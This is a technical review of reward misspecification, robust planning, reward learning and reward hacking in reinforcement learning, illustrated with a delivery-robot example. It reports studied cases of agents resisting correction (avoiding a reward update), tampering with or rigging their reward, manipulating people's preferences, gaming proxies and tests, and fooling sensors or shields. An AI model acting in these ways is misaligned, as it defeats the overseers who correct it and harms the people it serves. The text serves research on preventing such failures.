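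where *f* lists the visit counts of the chosen policy, *g* lists those of a rival policy, and *r* is a candidate reward. With a short list of candidates, a planner can find the best return for each one and then solve a single linear program. For a continuous set, the problem is NP-hard, a result that Oh and Kim credit to Huan Xu and Shie Mannor. The adversary now picks a reward and a rival policy together, so the return is no longer linear in its choice. Some methods first list every policy that is optimal for at least one candidate reward, since the solution is always a mix of these. Oh and Kim's algorithm finds them by moving between neighboring regions of the reward space, in time proportional to their number, but that number can be very large.

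Max-min compares points across regimes, so it needs a common zero, while minimizing regret does not. If every choice earned 10 extra points in the new regime, A would earn 10 in both regimes, and B would earn 4 in the old regime and 14 in the new one. Max-min would switch to A, although the extra points give no reason to act differently in either regime, and the regrets would stay the same. This matters when a learner infers rewards from behavior, because in a task that never ends, behavior cannot reveal such a constant. Both criteria need a common scale, which behavior does not reveal either. Doubling all rewards in the new regime would lower the share of A in the regret-minimizing mix from 60 to 43 percent.

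The delivery robot shows how much the zero point can matter. Suppose it doesn't know whether it is carrying ordinary parcels or blood when it reaches the flooded underpass. With parcels, the underpass is worth −106 and the bridge −9. With blood, the underpass is worth −340 and the bridge −360. Under max-min, the robot takes the underpass, because −340 is the better worst case. Blood deliveries score lower than parcels on either route, so they alone determine this choice. Under minimax regret, the robot balances a possible loss of 97 points from taking the underpass with parcels against a loss of 20 from taking the bridge with blood, and takes the bridge on 83 percent of trips.

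Neither criterion uses the probabilities of the regimes. An engineer who thought the new regime had a 10 percent chance would expect 9 points from A and 4 from B, and would prefer A until that chance reached 60 percent. Randomizing adds the assumption that the regime does not depend on the draw. An adversary who could see the robot's draw before choosing the regime could cause a regret of 4 after A and 6 after B, so the average regret would be above 2.4.

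### Regularization as robustness to reward changes

Many reinforcement learning algorithms regularize a policy by rewarding it for varying its actions, usually to improve exploration or stabilize training. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) proves that this regularization is equivalent to planning for the worst case over a set of rewards.

The link is visible in a single state. Let *r*(*a*) be the nominal reward of action *a*, and let the adversary add a change Δ(*a*) from some set *D*. The worst-case reward of a policy is then

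$$\min_{\Delta \in D} \sum_a \pi(a)\big[r(a) + \Delta(a)\big] = \sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) - \Omega(\pi)$$

where Ω(π) is the most that the adversary can take away from that policy. If the squares of the changes may add up to at most α², then Ω(π) is α times the square root of the sum of the squared action probabilities. A policy that always takes the same action loses α, while one that splits evenly between two actions loses only 0.71α. Subtracting a penalty for predictable behavior therefore gives the same result as solving the worst-case problem, and it is cheaper to compute.

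The most common regularizer is entropy, $H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. A weight τ, called the temperature, sets the size of the bonus. For *n* actions, and apart from a constant that does not affect the choice of policy, the matching set contains all changes that satisfy

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_a e^{-\Delta(a)/\tau} \le 1$$

To check this, let $q(a) = e^{-\Delta(a)/\tau}/n$. The condition then becomes $\sum_a q(a) \le 1$, and the adversary changes the expected reward by $-\tau\sum_a \pi(a)\log\big(n\,q(a)\big)$. This is lowest when $q = \pi$, where it equals the entropy bonus $\tau H(\pi)$ plus the constant $-\tau\log n$.

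In this set, the adversary can lower one action's reward only by raising another's. With two actions and τ = 1, lowering one reward by 0.5 points requires raising the other by at least 1.05, and no reward can be lowered by as much as log 2, or about 0.69 points. The worst change for a given policy lowers the rewards of the actions it favors and raises the others, so a policy can limit the damage by spreading its choices across actions.

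Such a set covers modest errors in the reward but not a missing term. With a nominal reward of −6 for the underpass and −9 for the bridge, an entropy-regularized robot with temperature τ = 1 takes the underpass on 95 percent of trips. A flood lowers the underpass's reward by 100 and leaves the bridge's unchanged, a change that is outside the set at every temperature. Raising the temperature makes the robot choose more randomly, but it would still enter the water on more than half of its trips.

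Derman and colleagues note that Eysenbach and Levine had already related entropy methods to robustness against changes in either the reward or the dynamics. In Derman and colleagues' general result, a penalty on the policy alone accounts only for an uncertain reward. They add a second penalty that depends on the value function to cover uncertain dynamics, because the damage from a changed transition probability depends on how much the next states are worth.

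### Choosing a set that contains the new regime

A worst-case guarantee does not apply if the new regime lies outside the uncertainty set. Grand-Clément notes that when engineers build the set from data, a robust policy achieves its guaranteed return with at least the probability that the set contains the true dynamics. With a 95 percent confidence set, that probability is at least 95 percent, provided the dynamics stay the same.

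After a shift, the confidence set still describes the environment where the data were collected. If the robot has logged 20 floods in 1,000 trips at home, a 95 percent confidence interval for the flood rate runs from about 1.1 to 2.9 percent. Even at 2.9 percent, the underpass is worth −8.9, slightly better than the bridge, so the robust planner chooses the underpass, as an ordinary planner would. In a city where the underpass floods on half of all trips, that choice averages −56.

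Engineers can widen the set by judgment instead of taking it from the data. They don't have to predict a rate of 50 percent, since the robot will take the bridge if the set includes any rate above 3 percent. This works when someone can name the quantity that might change and give it a generous range, but it doesn't help with a change that nobody thought of.

### Pessimism and coupled uncertainty

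Wider sets also worsen a second problem, which is that a rectangular set lets every state take its worst-case values at once. In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) consider this rare in practice. They propose a coupled set, in which the adversary can make at most *D* states deviate from their nominal values, and they prove a bound on how large *D* must be if states deviate independently. If each of 100 states deviates with probability 2 percent, the bound shows at least a 95 percent chance that no more than 6 deviate at the same time, so the planner can prepare for 6 deviations instead of 100.

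If the adversary chooses in advance which states will deviate, the problem is NP-hard in general, but it is solvable in polynomial time when only the rewards are uncertain and each state's set of possible rewards is simple enough. If deviations occur during the process and the planner observes each one afterwards, the planner can include the adversary's remaining budget of deviations in the state and solve the problem by working backward from the final step.

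Mannor and colleagues tested this second version on a simulated store that could hold 20 items and had 10 customers on an average day. On random rush days, 20 customers came at once. Over 100 days, a policy that planned for up to a suitable number of rush days earned about as much as one that knew the probability of a rush. Policies that planned for no rush days, or for a rush every day, did worse.

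A small budget of deviations suits isolated accidents better than a change that affects many states at once. In a rainier city, every underpass floods more often, and a budget of 6 deviations rules that case out. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clement, 2018) links the states differently, by building all transition probabilities as fixed mixes of a few shared factors. The adversary varies the factors, so one factor for rain could raise every flood rate together. In two numerical examples, the paper's robust policies had better returns than policies based on an s-rectangular set, both in the worst case and under the nominal dynamics.

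Grand-Clément's 2026 notes narrow this result. The efficient algorithm needs rewards that do not depend on the next state. Without that condition, the problem is NP-hard even with a single factor. With it, every stationary policy has the same worst-case return as if the adversary could choose from the same ranges separately for each state and action, so the shared factors rule out some combinations without improving the worst case.

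Robust planning is easier to defend against the charge of pessimism when the rewards are uncertain, because planning over uncertain rewards does not require rectangularity. Engineers can treat the penalty per minute as one unknown number that applies on every street, so the planner will not prepare for a world in which the penalty is low on one road and high on the next.

### A wrong objective stays wrong

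Robustness to uncertain dynamics cannot repair a faulty reward. With the flat 8-point deduction, the robot would still prefer the underpass to the bridge even if its engineers widened the uncertainty set to cover flood rates from 0 to 100 percent.

The natural fix is to include other rewards in the set. If the candidates are the flat reward and the one with separate deductions, at a flood rate of 50 percent the underpass is worth −8 or −56 and the bridge is worth −9 under both, so max-min selects the bridge. But someone has to supply the right candidate, either by hand or with a method that infers several plausible rewards and plans for the worst of them. If no candidate deducts points for water, the robot still drives into the underpass. Too much caution can also do harm, since adding a candidate that deducts 200 points for the bridge, in case it is unsafe, would send the robot back to the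 underpass.

A system can sometimes do better by finding out which reward applies. When only one of two actions gives a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the policy that mixes them evenly has an expected return of 5. Grand-Clément points out that an agent able to see its rewards could try one action at random, keep it if it gives the reward, and otherwise switch. Its expected return would be 9.5, with 0.5 from the first step and 9 from all later ones. This advantage disappears if the uncertainty set also contains every mixture of the two reward functions, because the adversary can then set the reward for both actions to 0.5, which gives every policy a return of 5.

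The observed rewards must also come from the intended reward function. A robot whose reward function has no term for water logs −6 for the flooded underpass, the same as on a dry day, so the logged rewards give it no reason to switch.

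## Arguments for fixing a reward and for deriving it again

The usual argument for keeping the intended reward in a new setting assumes that the system can find a good policy for that reward. Real learners have limited time, memory and computing power, so they may serve their designers better with a different reward.

### A different reward for each learner

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define the optimal reward for a given learner. They start with a fitness function *F*, which scores a whole history of behavior and plays the part of the intended reward. The optimal reward is the one that leads the learner to the highest expected fitness:

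$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\ \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\,E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

Here *A* is the learner, *E* is an environment drawn from a distribution *P*, and *h* is the history that results when *A* learns in *E* with reward *r*. Changing the learner or the environments can change the optimal reward even when *F* stays the same. The optimal reward never does worse than rewarding fitness directly, because the search includes that option.

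Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 rewards on an agent that lived on a small grid with two boxes. To eat, the agent had to open a closed box and take the food at the very next step. Fitness was the number of meals. In the first condition, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and food was always available. In the second, it lived for 20,000 steps and food was available only in the second half. Under both conditions, the best reward favored opening boxes as well as eating, and it led to more meals than any reward based on eating alone. However, a hungry agent that had just opened a box received 0.1 or 0.2 points under the first condition and −0.01 under the second, where most other hungry states gave −0.05. Some other rewards led the agent to open boxes more often, but left it too little time to eat.

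Bratman, Singh and colleagues, in *Strong Mitigation*, describe such rewards as a way to mitigate limited computing resources. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) also changes the reward during training. In one example, the designer gives the lowest possible reward to one bad action and the highest to all the others. Once the learner drops that action, the designer lowers the reward for the next one too. The designer's goal stays the same, but the most useful reward depends on what the learner already does.

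These results support deriving the proxy again, but not deriving the intention behind it again. They also depend on designers being able to measure fitness in every environment that matters. A reward fitted to a weak learner may fail with a stronger one. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) points out that a reward can help a limited agent even if it changes which policy is optimal. An agent without those limits might find the new optimal policy and do worse by the designers' standard.

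### Learning a reward while pursuing it

A system that keeps learning its reward during use can influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a learning process by the probability *P*(*R* | *h*) that it assigns to each candidate reward *R* after a complete history *h*. The process is riggable if the expected final reward function depends on the agent's policy.

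Their example is a child who asks a parent which career to choose, and the same numbers apply to a robot at a new depot. The robot's job is either handling parcels, worth 10 points, or cleaning, worth 1, and it treats the answer of the first supervisor it asks as final. If it knows that Ana will say parcels and Ben will say cleaning, it asks Ana. The robot learns nothing from her answer, because it chose its own job by choosing whom to ask.

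Now suppose that asking Ana takes 1 point off the robot's score, whatever the job. The robot still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point it would get after asking Ben. Yet this is the worse choice by both rewards: the robot ends up with 9 points instead of 10 by the parcel reward, and 0 instead of 1 by the cleaning reward. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabeling of its rewards would produce a loss of this kind.

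A process is uninfluenceable if the reward depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. Formally, each possible environment μ must have its own probabilities *P*(*R* | μ) such that

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

This holds if the company has already decided on the job and told both supervisors, because either answer reveals the same fact. If Ana and Ben each toss a coin instead, the robot can't improve its odds by picking one of them, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because when the coins disagree, the robot's choice of supervisor determines its job.

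An agent may also avoid learning. In one of the paper's gridworld tests, both parents would have named the job worth 1 if asked. The agent asked neither, so it stayed evenly unsure and went straight for the money, with an expected reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under the correct reward, it scored −0.1 when it could have scored 0.9.

The proposed remedy is for the agent to pursue the reward it would have learned under a fixed default policy, such as always asking Ana. Nothing the agent does can change that reward, but someone has to choose and define the default in advance. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process which people can modify at run time "will almost certainly be riggable". Their argument is weaker when engineers collect new evidence with the robot switched off and then install a fixed reward, because the robot isn't pursuing anything while the engineers learn.

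### Judging plans by the current reward

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues study agents that interfere with the reward process. An agent might rewrite the reward function, influence the feedback that trains the function, or feed the function false information. Exploiting a badly written reward without such interference does not count as tampering. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* cites evidence that frontier models are capable of weak forms of reward tampering in engineered scenarios.

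To remove the incentive to rewrite the reward function, Everitt and colleagues recommend an older idea, which they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber. Let $\Theta_t$ be the reward function in force at time *t*. When a standard agent plans at time *k*, it maximizes the sum on the left, while an agent that uses current-reward optimization maximizes the sum on the right:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

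The second agent gains nothing by installing a reward function that gives higher rewards, because it judges the future by its current one. It may still have a reason to block a correction, depending on how it predicts its own later behavior.

Suppose the delivery robot's reward has no water term, and an update at the depot tonight will add one. The robot expects ten wet trips this month. After the update it would take the bridge on those trips, which scores 3 points lower per trip by its current reward, or 30 in all. If the robot accounts for this loss when it plans, a 5-minute detour to avoid the depot is worthwhile. If it instead plans as though it will always use its current reward, the update doesn't affect its calculation, so it has no reason to make the detour.

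Everitt and colleagues call the first kind of agent TI-considering and the second TI-ignoring (TI stands for time inconsistency). They compare them in a gridworld where the initial reward wrongly favors rocks over diamonds and visiting the user corrects it. An optimal TI-considering agent avoids the user and gathers rocks. An optimal TI-ignoring agent accepts the correction and gathers diamonds, provided the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions and scores only the state of the world.

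Accepting corrections also has drawbacks. The TI-ignoring robot has no incentive to seek a correction either, so it drives into the water until the update arrives. It would also accept an attacker's update as readily as the company's. Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns the idea into a training method. When an agent receives a reward it did not expect, the method trains two copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both copies using the current reward model and value estimates, and keeps the experience only if doing so doesn't lower the score. In four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, the method performed about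 as well as training on the true reward.

If each score is within ε of the true return, accepting an experience can lower the true return by at most 2ε. But if a robot's reward model has no water term, ε is at least 100 for a flooded crossing. The guarantee then allows a loss of 200 points, while the actual loss is 97.

The method could block a repair. Suppose engineers add the penalty, and the robot logs −106 in a flooded underpass. The copy that learns from this takes the bridge, which the old reward model scores at −9. The other copy keeps using the underpass and scores −6, so the method discards the evidence. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a miscalibrated initial evaluator can entrench bad preferences. Their method also needs starting data that contain no reward hacking.

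They also tested freezing a reward model after fitting it to the starting data. Training on the frozen model matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, but performance collapsed where the model contained errors.

### When the system can change what people want

Everitt and colleagues assume that the intended task is fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. Its dynamic-reward MDP adds a variable θ for a person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the system's actions affect both θ and the state of the world through transition probabilities $T(s',\theta' \mid s,\theta,a)$.

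In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Each showing is worth −100 under his original reward function, but the first one turns him into a believer, and his new reward function assigns +100 to each showing. A system that adds up Bob's rewards as he experiences them gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps, so it has an incentive to convert him.

Freezing Bob's original reward would prevent this, but it can also lead a system to influence people. In another example, Derek has always wanted to be a poet but would dislike the life. A system that keeps using his initial reward pushes him to become one, and he then experiences a reward of −10 at every step.

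Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| Objective | How it judges the system's behavior | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's reward function at each step | Encourages the system to make people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | By the reward function the person ends up with | Gives earlier objections no weight |
| Initial reward | By the reward function at the start | Can lock in early preferences or push people into lives they dislike |
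| Natural shifts | By the reward functions the person would have had without the system | Rules out improvement on that path and can still encourage influence |
| Constrained real-time | As in real-time reward, but the system may not alter how preferences evolve | Often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | By the next step alone | Makes the system less capable, and clickbait still pays |
| Privileged reward | By one reward function chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and it can still encourage influence |
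| ParetoUD | Every reward function the person could have must rate the policy at least as good as inaction | Inaction may be the only policy that qualifies |

The first four, along with myopic and privileged reward, can encourage unwanted influence. The other two avoid it but may leave the system nothing useful to do. For example, under Bob's original reward function, any policy that sometimes shows him conspiracy theories is worse than inaction, so ParetoUD permits only inaction.

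Retraining on fresh feedback does not necessarily help, because Bob the believer would ask for more of the same. If the system has already changed the people who supply the evidence, there is less reason to collect new evidence while the system is off.

The examples are tiny and use invented numbers, so they prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about finding acceptable compromises, because people manage to help one another without a settled theory of changing preferences.

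Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply that influence is unavoidable and that designers should govern it. They cite decades of research in which people's preferences depended on how researchers asked about them. In one classic experiment, people judged a medical treatment more favorably when they read its survival rate than when they read the equivalent death rate. A reward that is derived again therefore depends partly on how people are asked. Kanwal and Tran want preferences to develop in ways that people endorse on reflection, within limits that guard against manipulation. But someone still has to decide which influence counts as manipulation, and Carroll and colleagues had found no way to avoid that kind of judgment.

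### Hard limits with adjustable weights

Designers can also fix one part of a specification and leave the rest open. The delivery company might forbid its robots to enter water but let engineers adjust the penalty per minute for each kind of cargo. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes such problems as maximizing the expected return while keeping the probability of a violation below a threshold *p*. Lagrangian methods turn this limit into a penalty whose size changes during training. They often work in practice but cannot guarantee safety at any given time.

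A fixed limit can be wrong in a new setting. When the robot carries blood, a ban on water rules out the better route and lowers the score by 20 points.

An adversary who can alter only the weights could make the robot dawdle but could not send it into the water. An adversary who knows the limit could flood both routes and stop all deliveries. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) shows that optimal solutions to problems with safety limits are also vulnerable to false sensor readings. One likely reason is that the highest-scoring policy often takes all the risk the limit allows, which leaves no margin for error.

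### Runtime shields

A shield monitors a system while it runs and overrides its actions if necessary. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes the ideal as minimal interference, in which the shield steps in only when the system would otherwise violate its specification. Engineers can then change the reward without rebuilding the shield. But as *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) acknowledges, the shield needs at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe.

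Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build shields for robust MDPs, where the dynamics are uncertain. Their shield starts with a risk budget equal to the permitted probability of a violation. It allows an action only if the expected budget after the action is no larger than the budget before it, under the worst dynamics in the uncertainty set. A violation counts as a budget of 1.

Suppose the robot may enter water on 5 percent of trips and can't see it from outside. Its route has two underpasses, and each floods independently on up to 3 percent of trips. After a dry crossing of the first, the remaining budget *b* satisfies

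$$0.03 \times 1 + 0.97\,b = 0.05$$

so *b* is about 2.1 percent. The second underpass carries a 3 percent risk, so the shield lets the robot use it at most 69 percent of the time. A shield that relied on a single estimate of 2 percent would always allow both crossings. If the true rate were 3 percent, the total risk would be 1 − 0.97² = 5.9 percent, which is over the limit. In the paper's experiments, shields built on such point estimates did violate safety.

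Like any robust policy, a robust shield built from one city's records may fail in another. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) describes a shield that infers hidden features of the dynamics during use. It reduced violations under unfamiliar conditions, but only in simulation, and it requires earlier data and assumptions about how the penalty for a violation is structured.

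An adversary can bypass a shield by deceiving the sensors it relies on. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes attacks that work on safety-trained controllers without access to their internal workings. One form of regularization helped defend against the attacks in that study, but adversarial training protected controllers inconsistently. Although the study did not attack shields, a shield that reads the same sensors as the controller would receive the same false data. An adversary could also make a dry road look wet, which could trigger the shield and leave the robot stranded.

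### A narrower operating domain

The company could instead keep the reward and stop using the robot in conditions the reward doesn't suit. Recalls of driverless cars have used the same remedy. If the robot runs only in dry weather, the missing water term matters less. But the company loses the wet-day deliveries, including any of blood, and it needs a reliable way to tell when conditions are about to leave the permitted range.

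An adversary can exploit the boundary by sending a false flood warning, which would take the whole fleet off the streets, or by suppressing a true one, which would keep the robots running with a reward that nobody designed for floods.

### Updates approved by outsiders

Another compromise is to let the reward change only when people outside the system's influence approve. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, the decision should depend on facts the robot can't alter. Reviewers who watch only clips the robot selects do not meet this condition. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent may treat the people who specify and enforce its goals as part of the environment to shape.

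Everitt and colleagues suggest combining two of their designs. The system would learn its reward from people through a process it cannot influence, but would ignore possible changes to that process when it plans. If the learning went wrong, people could switch off the learning and freeze the current reward, and the system would have no incentive to stop them.

Approval takes time, and the old reward stays in force while reviewers deliberate. An adversary who floods them with false reports can prolong the delay, and one who deceives or bribes them can get them to approve a harmful reward for the whole fleet. Street cameras that the company doesn't control would give the reviewers evidence that the robot can't influence, but an attacker could tamper with those cameras too.

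## Simulation experiments that change the world and keep the reward

In a simulation, researchers can write down both the intended reward and a proxy for it. They can train a system on the proxy and score it by the intended reward, then change the system's ability or its environment while keeping the proxy the same. On a real street, they can't measure exactly how far a proxy departs from the intended reward, because nobody has written the intended reward down.

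### Stronger agents with the same reward

Pan and colleagues ran such tests in four simulators. In the traffic simulator, the system sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. In a COVID simulator with data from Austin, Texas, it raises, lowers or maintains the level of social distancing each day. In a glucose simulator, it chooses a diabetic patient's insulin dose every five minutes, and in the game Riverraid, it flies a plane. The researchers trained policy networks of many sizes for each of nine flawed proxies, and the largest networks had at least a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest.

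| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of error | Did larger networks lower the intended reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Wrong weights | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Wrong weights | Yes, sharply |
| Traffic | Speed instead of commuting time | Wrong concept | Yes, sharply |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Restricted scope | Yes, sharply |
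| COVID | Too small a penalty for harm to health | Wrong weights | No |
| COVID | No political cost | Wrong concept | Yes, sharply |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Wrong weights | No |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | Wrong concept | No |
| Glucose | Health risk instead of treatment cost | Wrong concept | Yes, but not sharply |

The car held on the ramp, which comes from the third row, shows how a drop can be sharp. Suppose ten cars are driving along 600 meters of highway and one is on the ramp. If it merges, all eleven travel at 25 meters per second and need 24 seconds. If it stops, the other ten travel at 30 meters per second and need 20 seconds, while the eleventh is stuck for, say, 270 seconds. The averages are then

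$$\text{speed: } \frac{10 \times 30 + 0}{11} \approx 27.3 \qquad\qquad \text{commute: } \frac{10 \times 20 + 270}{11} \approx 42.7$$

Stopping the car raises the proxy reward from 25 to 27.3 but adds almost 19 seconds to the average commute. A compromise may score worse than either merging or stopping, because a car that hesitates and then merges still slows the traffic behind it. If so, training can't move gradually from merging to stopping, and a network that discovers stopping switches to it completely. Pan and colleagues call such a switch a phase transition. Behavior changed in kind at the drops in true reward they examined, so results from smaller networks were little help in predicting those drops.

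In the COVID simulator, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. But the proxy left out the political cost of strict rules when few infections are visible. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, which reuses the simulator, lists a weight of 10 each for infections and political cost, so the omitted term was not minor.

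Size is only one measure of an agent's ability. Finer control of acceleration also lowered the intended reward in traffic, and more COVID testing, which gave the system better information, lowered it slightly. In Riverraid, one proxy put too little weight on smooth movement. Longer training on it first raised the intended reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had not lowered it. A proxy marked "no" in the table may therefore still fail when an agent becomes stronger in some other way.

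Two obvious safeguards worked poorly. Checking that the proxy correlates with the intended reward was not enough, because reward hacking occurred even where the correlation was strongly positive. The other safeguard was a detector that compared a new policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. Given one bad and one acceptable policy, it rated the bad one as more suspicious 89 percent of the time in one traffic task, but only 45 percent of the time in the COVID task, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

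### Whether more ability makes hacking worse

Later studies reuse these simulators, sometimes swapping the proxy and the intended reward. Pan and colleagues trained the glucose system to reduce health risk and scored it by cost. They priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit offsets the cost of about 4,200 units. The larger networks' extra insulin cost more than the visits it prevented. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) instead treats cost as the proxy and health as the intended reward. Results from the two papers are not directly comparable, because a policy that improves health through expensive insulin use fails by Pan and colleagues' standard but succeeds by the later paper's.

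Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues corrected the proxy rewards using simulated human preferences, then trained new policies on the corrected rewards for longer than before. With longer training, the intended reward held steady or improved in the traffic and COVID simulations but eventually deteriorated in glucose control, much as it does when policies overoptimize a reward model.

Results on ability are more mixed in experiments with language models. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted a set of gridworlds from 2017 into text. In Boat Race, an agent should complete laps of a track, but the proxy rewards it for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. After reinforcement learning, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters stepped on and off a single arrow. They earned about 22 points on the proxy and almost none on a hidden score for laps, which has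 a maximum of about 50. Çağatan and Zhao blame poor exploration, since the models found the loop at once and never tried a lap. The proxy also gave them little incentive to try one, since a much larger model that completed laps without this training earned only 24 points on it.

In another of their gridworlds, the proxy penalizes a shortcut only when a supervisor is present. Increasing model size from 7 to 14 billion parameters raised both the proxy and hidden scores by about 15 points in the better runs, so the gap between them did not change. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports something similar for models of three sizes trained with the same weak grader. At each size, the grader wrongly gave credit about 39 percent of the time at the first checkpoint, and that rate rose by about 25 percentage points during training. The larger models still produced better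 answers according to a panel of stronger graders.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) most directly challenges the idea that stronger agents hack more. It gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with a written specification and visible tests of single features. Hidden tests then combined the same features. Nearly all agents passed almost all the visible tests, but stronger models passed more of the hidden ones, so the gap between their two pass rates was smaller. However, the gap can reflect inability as well as hacking, because an agent that honestly tries to build a database but fails to make its parts work together gets the same score as one that games the tests. Some of the stronger models' advantage may therefore come from better programming.

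Task size had the opposite effect. Among the worst tenth of runs, the starting gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. An agent can therefore become more capable and still hack more if people give it larger tasks.

These results are consistent with each other if greater ability helps an agent both do the intended task and find strategies that only the proxy favors. In the traffic simulator, the second effect was stronger because the strategy that scored highest on the proxy was a bad one that small networks did not find. A better proxy changes the balance between the two effects. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reward that took account of the correct answer reduced hacking, and hacking fell further in larger models, but a model with 32 billion parameters still had a hacking rate of 11.9 percent. Training also affects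 hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two closely related DeepSeek models on identical tasks and finds much more hacking in the one trained with reinforcement learning.

Researchers have also found sudden changes in language models. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) finds a threshold of scale for hacking in its test environment. But such changes may be more predictable than Pan and colleagues feared. *SimHack* (2026) describes a tool that learns from reference training runs to forecast when detectable hacking will begin in a new run. Its forecasts captured how the onset shifted with model size, learning rate and the order of prompts. They require observations of similar earlier runs, which the designers of a new system may not have.

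### A second goal and a learned reward

A fixed reward can also be applied in a new environment. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained a network to predict the reward in a small gridworld. In each episode, one goal block appeared in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The agent got 1 point for covering it and 0 otherwise. The network was trained on images from before and after each step, along with the true reward, which is better data than most reward learning provides.

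The network predicted the reward well, but by an unexpected rule. Inspection of which pixels affected its output suggested that the output depended only on whether a goal block was visible after the step, not on where the agent was. The network returned 0 if a goal block was visible and 1 if none was. This worked in training because the agent hides the goal block by moving onto it. To test the explanation, Michaud and colleagues removed the goal from an image, and the network returned nearly 1.

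They then put goals in both corners. When the agent covered one goal, the other remained visible, so the learned reward returned about 0 instead of 1. Elsewhere it returned slightly negative values instead of 0. Yet policies trained on this reward did almost as well as policies trained on the true one.

The second goal had lowered the outputs but kept them in the right order. Suppose the reward is −0.1 per step while both goals are visible and 0 once the agent covers one. The agent loses 0.1 points for each step it delays, so its best policy is to reach a goal quickly, which is also the best policy under the true reward.

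This luck depends on what else is in the world. Michaud and colleagues imagine an object that deletes all the goals when the agent touches it. The learned reward would return 1 for the empty grid, so the agent would head for the object and earn nothing by the true reward. The agent could also fail if the world had a pit that ends the episode. At −0.1 per step, it would lose about 0.2 points reaching a pit two steps away and about 0.6 reaching a goal six steps away, so it would jump into the pit. Çağatan and Zhao saw a related failure even with a correct reward. In a gridworld that deducts a point per step, their smaller models learned to walk into water because they lost fewer points by ending the episode than by wandering without finding the goal.

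Michaud and colleagues found another shortcut in the video game Seaquest, where the learned reward relied mostly on the score display. After they removed the display, the learned reward's predictions became noisy, and the return of a policy trained on it fell from 712 to 540. But the return of a policy trained on the true reward also fell, from 1,746 to 934, so the learned reward alone cannot explain the decline. Inspecting a reward can reveal what it depends on, but learning whether that dependence does harm still requires training a policy or working out the best one.

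### A correct reward and a moved coin

The coin experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses as an example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). It serves as a control for the experiments above, because its reward is correct before and after the change. In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past it to the end of the level.

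A further test suggests that the agent's goal was simply to move right, although the safety report says it went to the coin's original location. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it reached the wall. The critic, a second network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, whether or not a coin was visible. So the two networks had learned different goals, and both were wrong even though the reward was correct.

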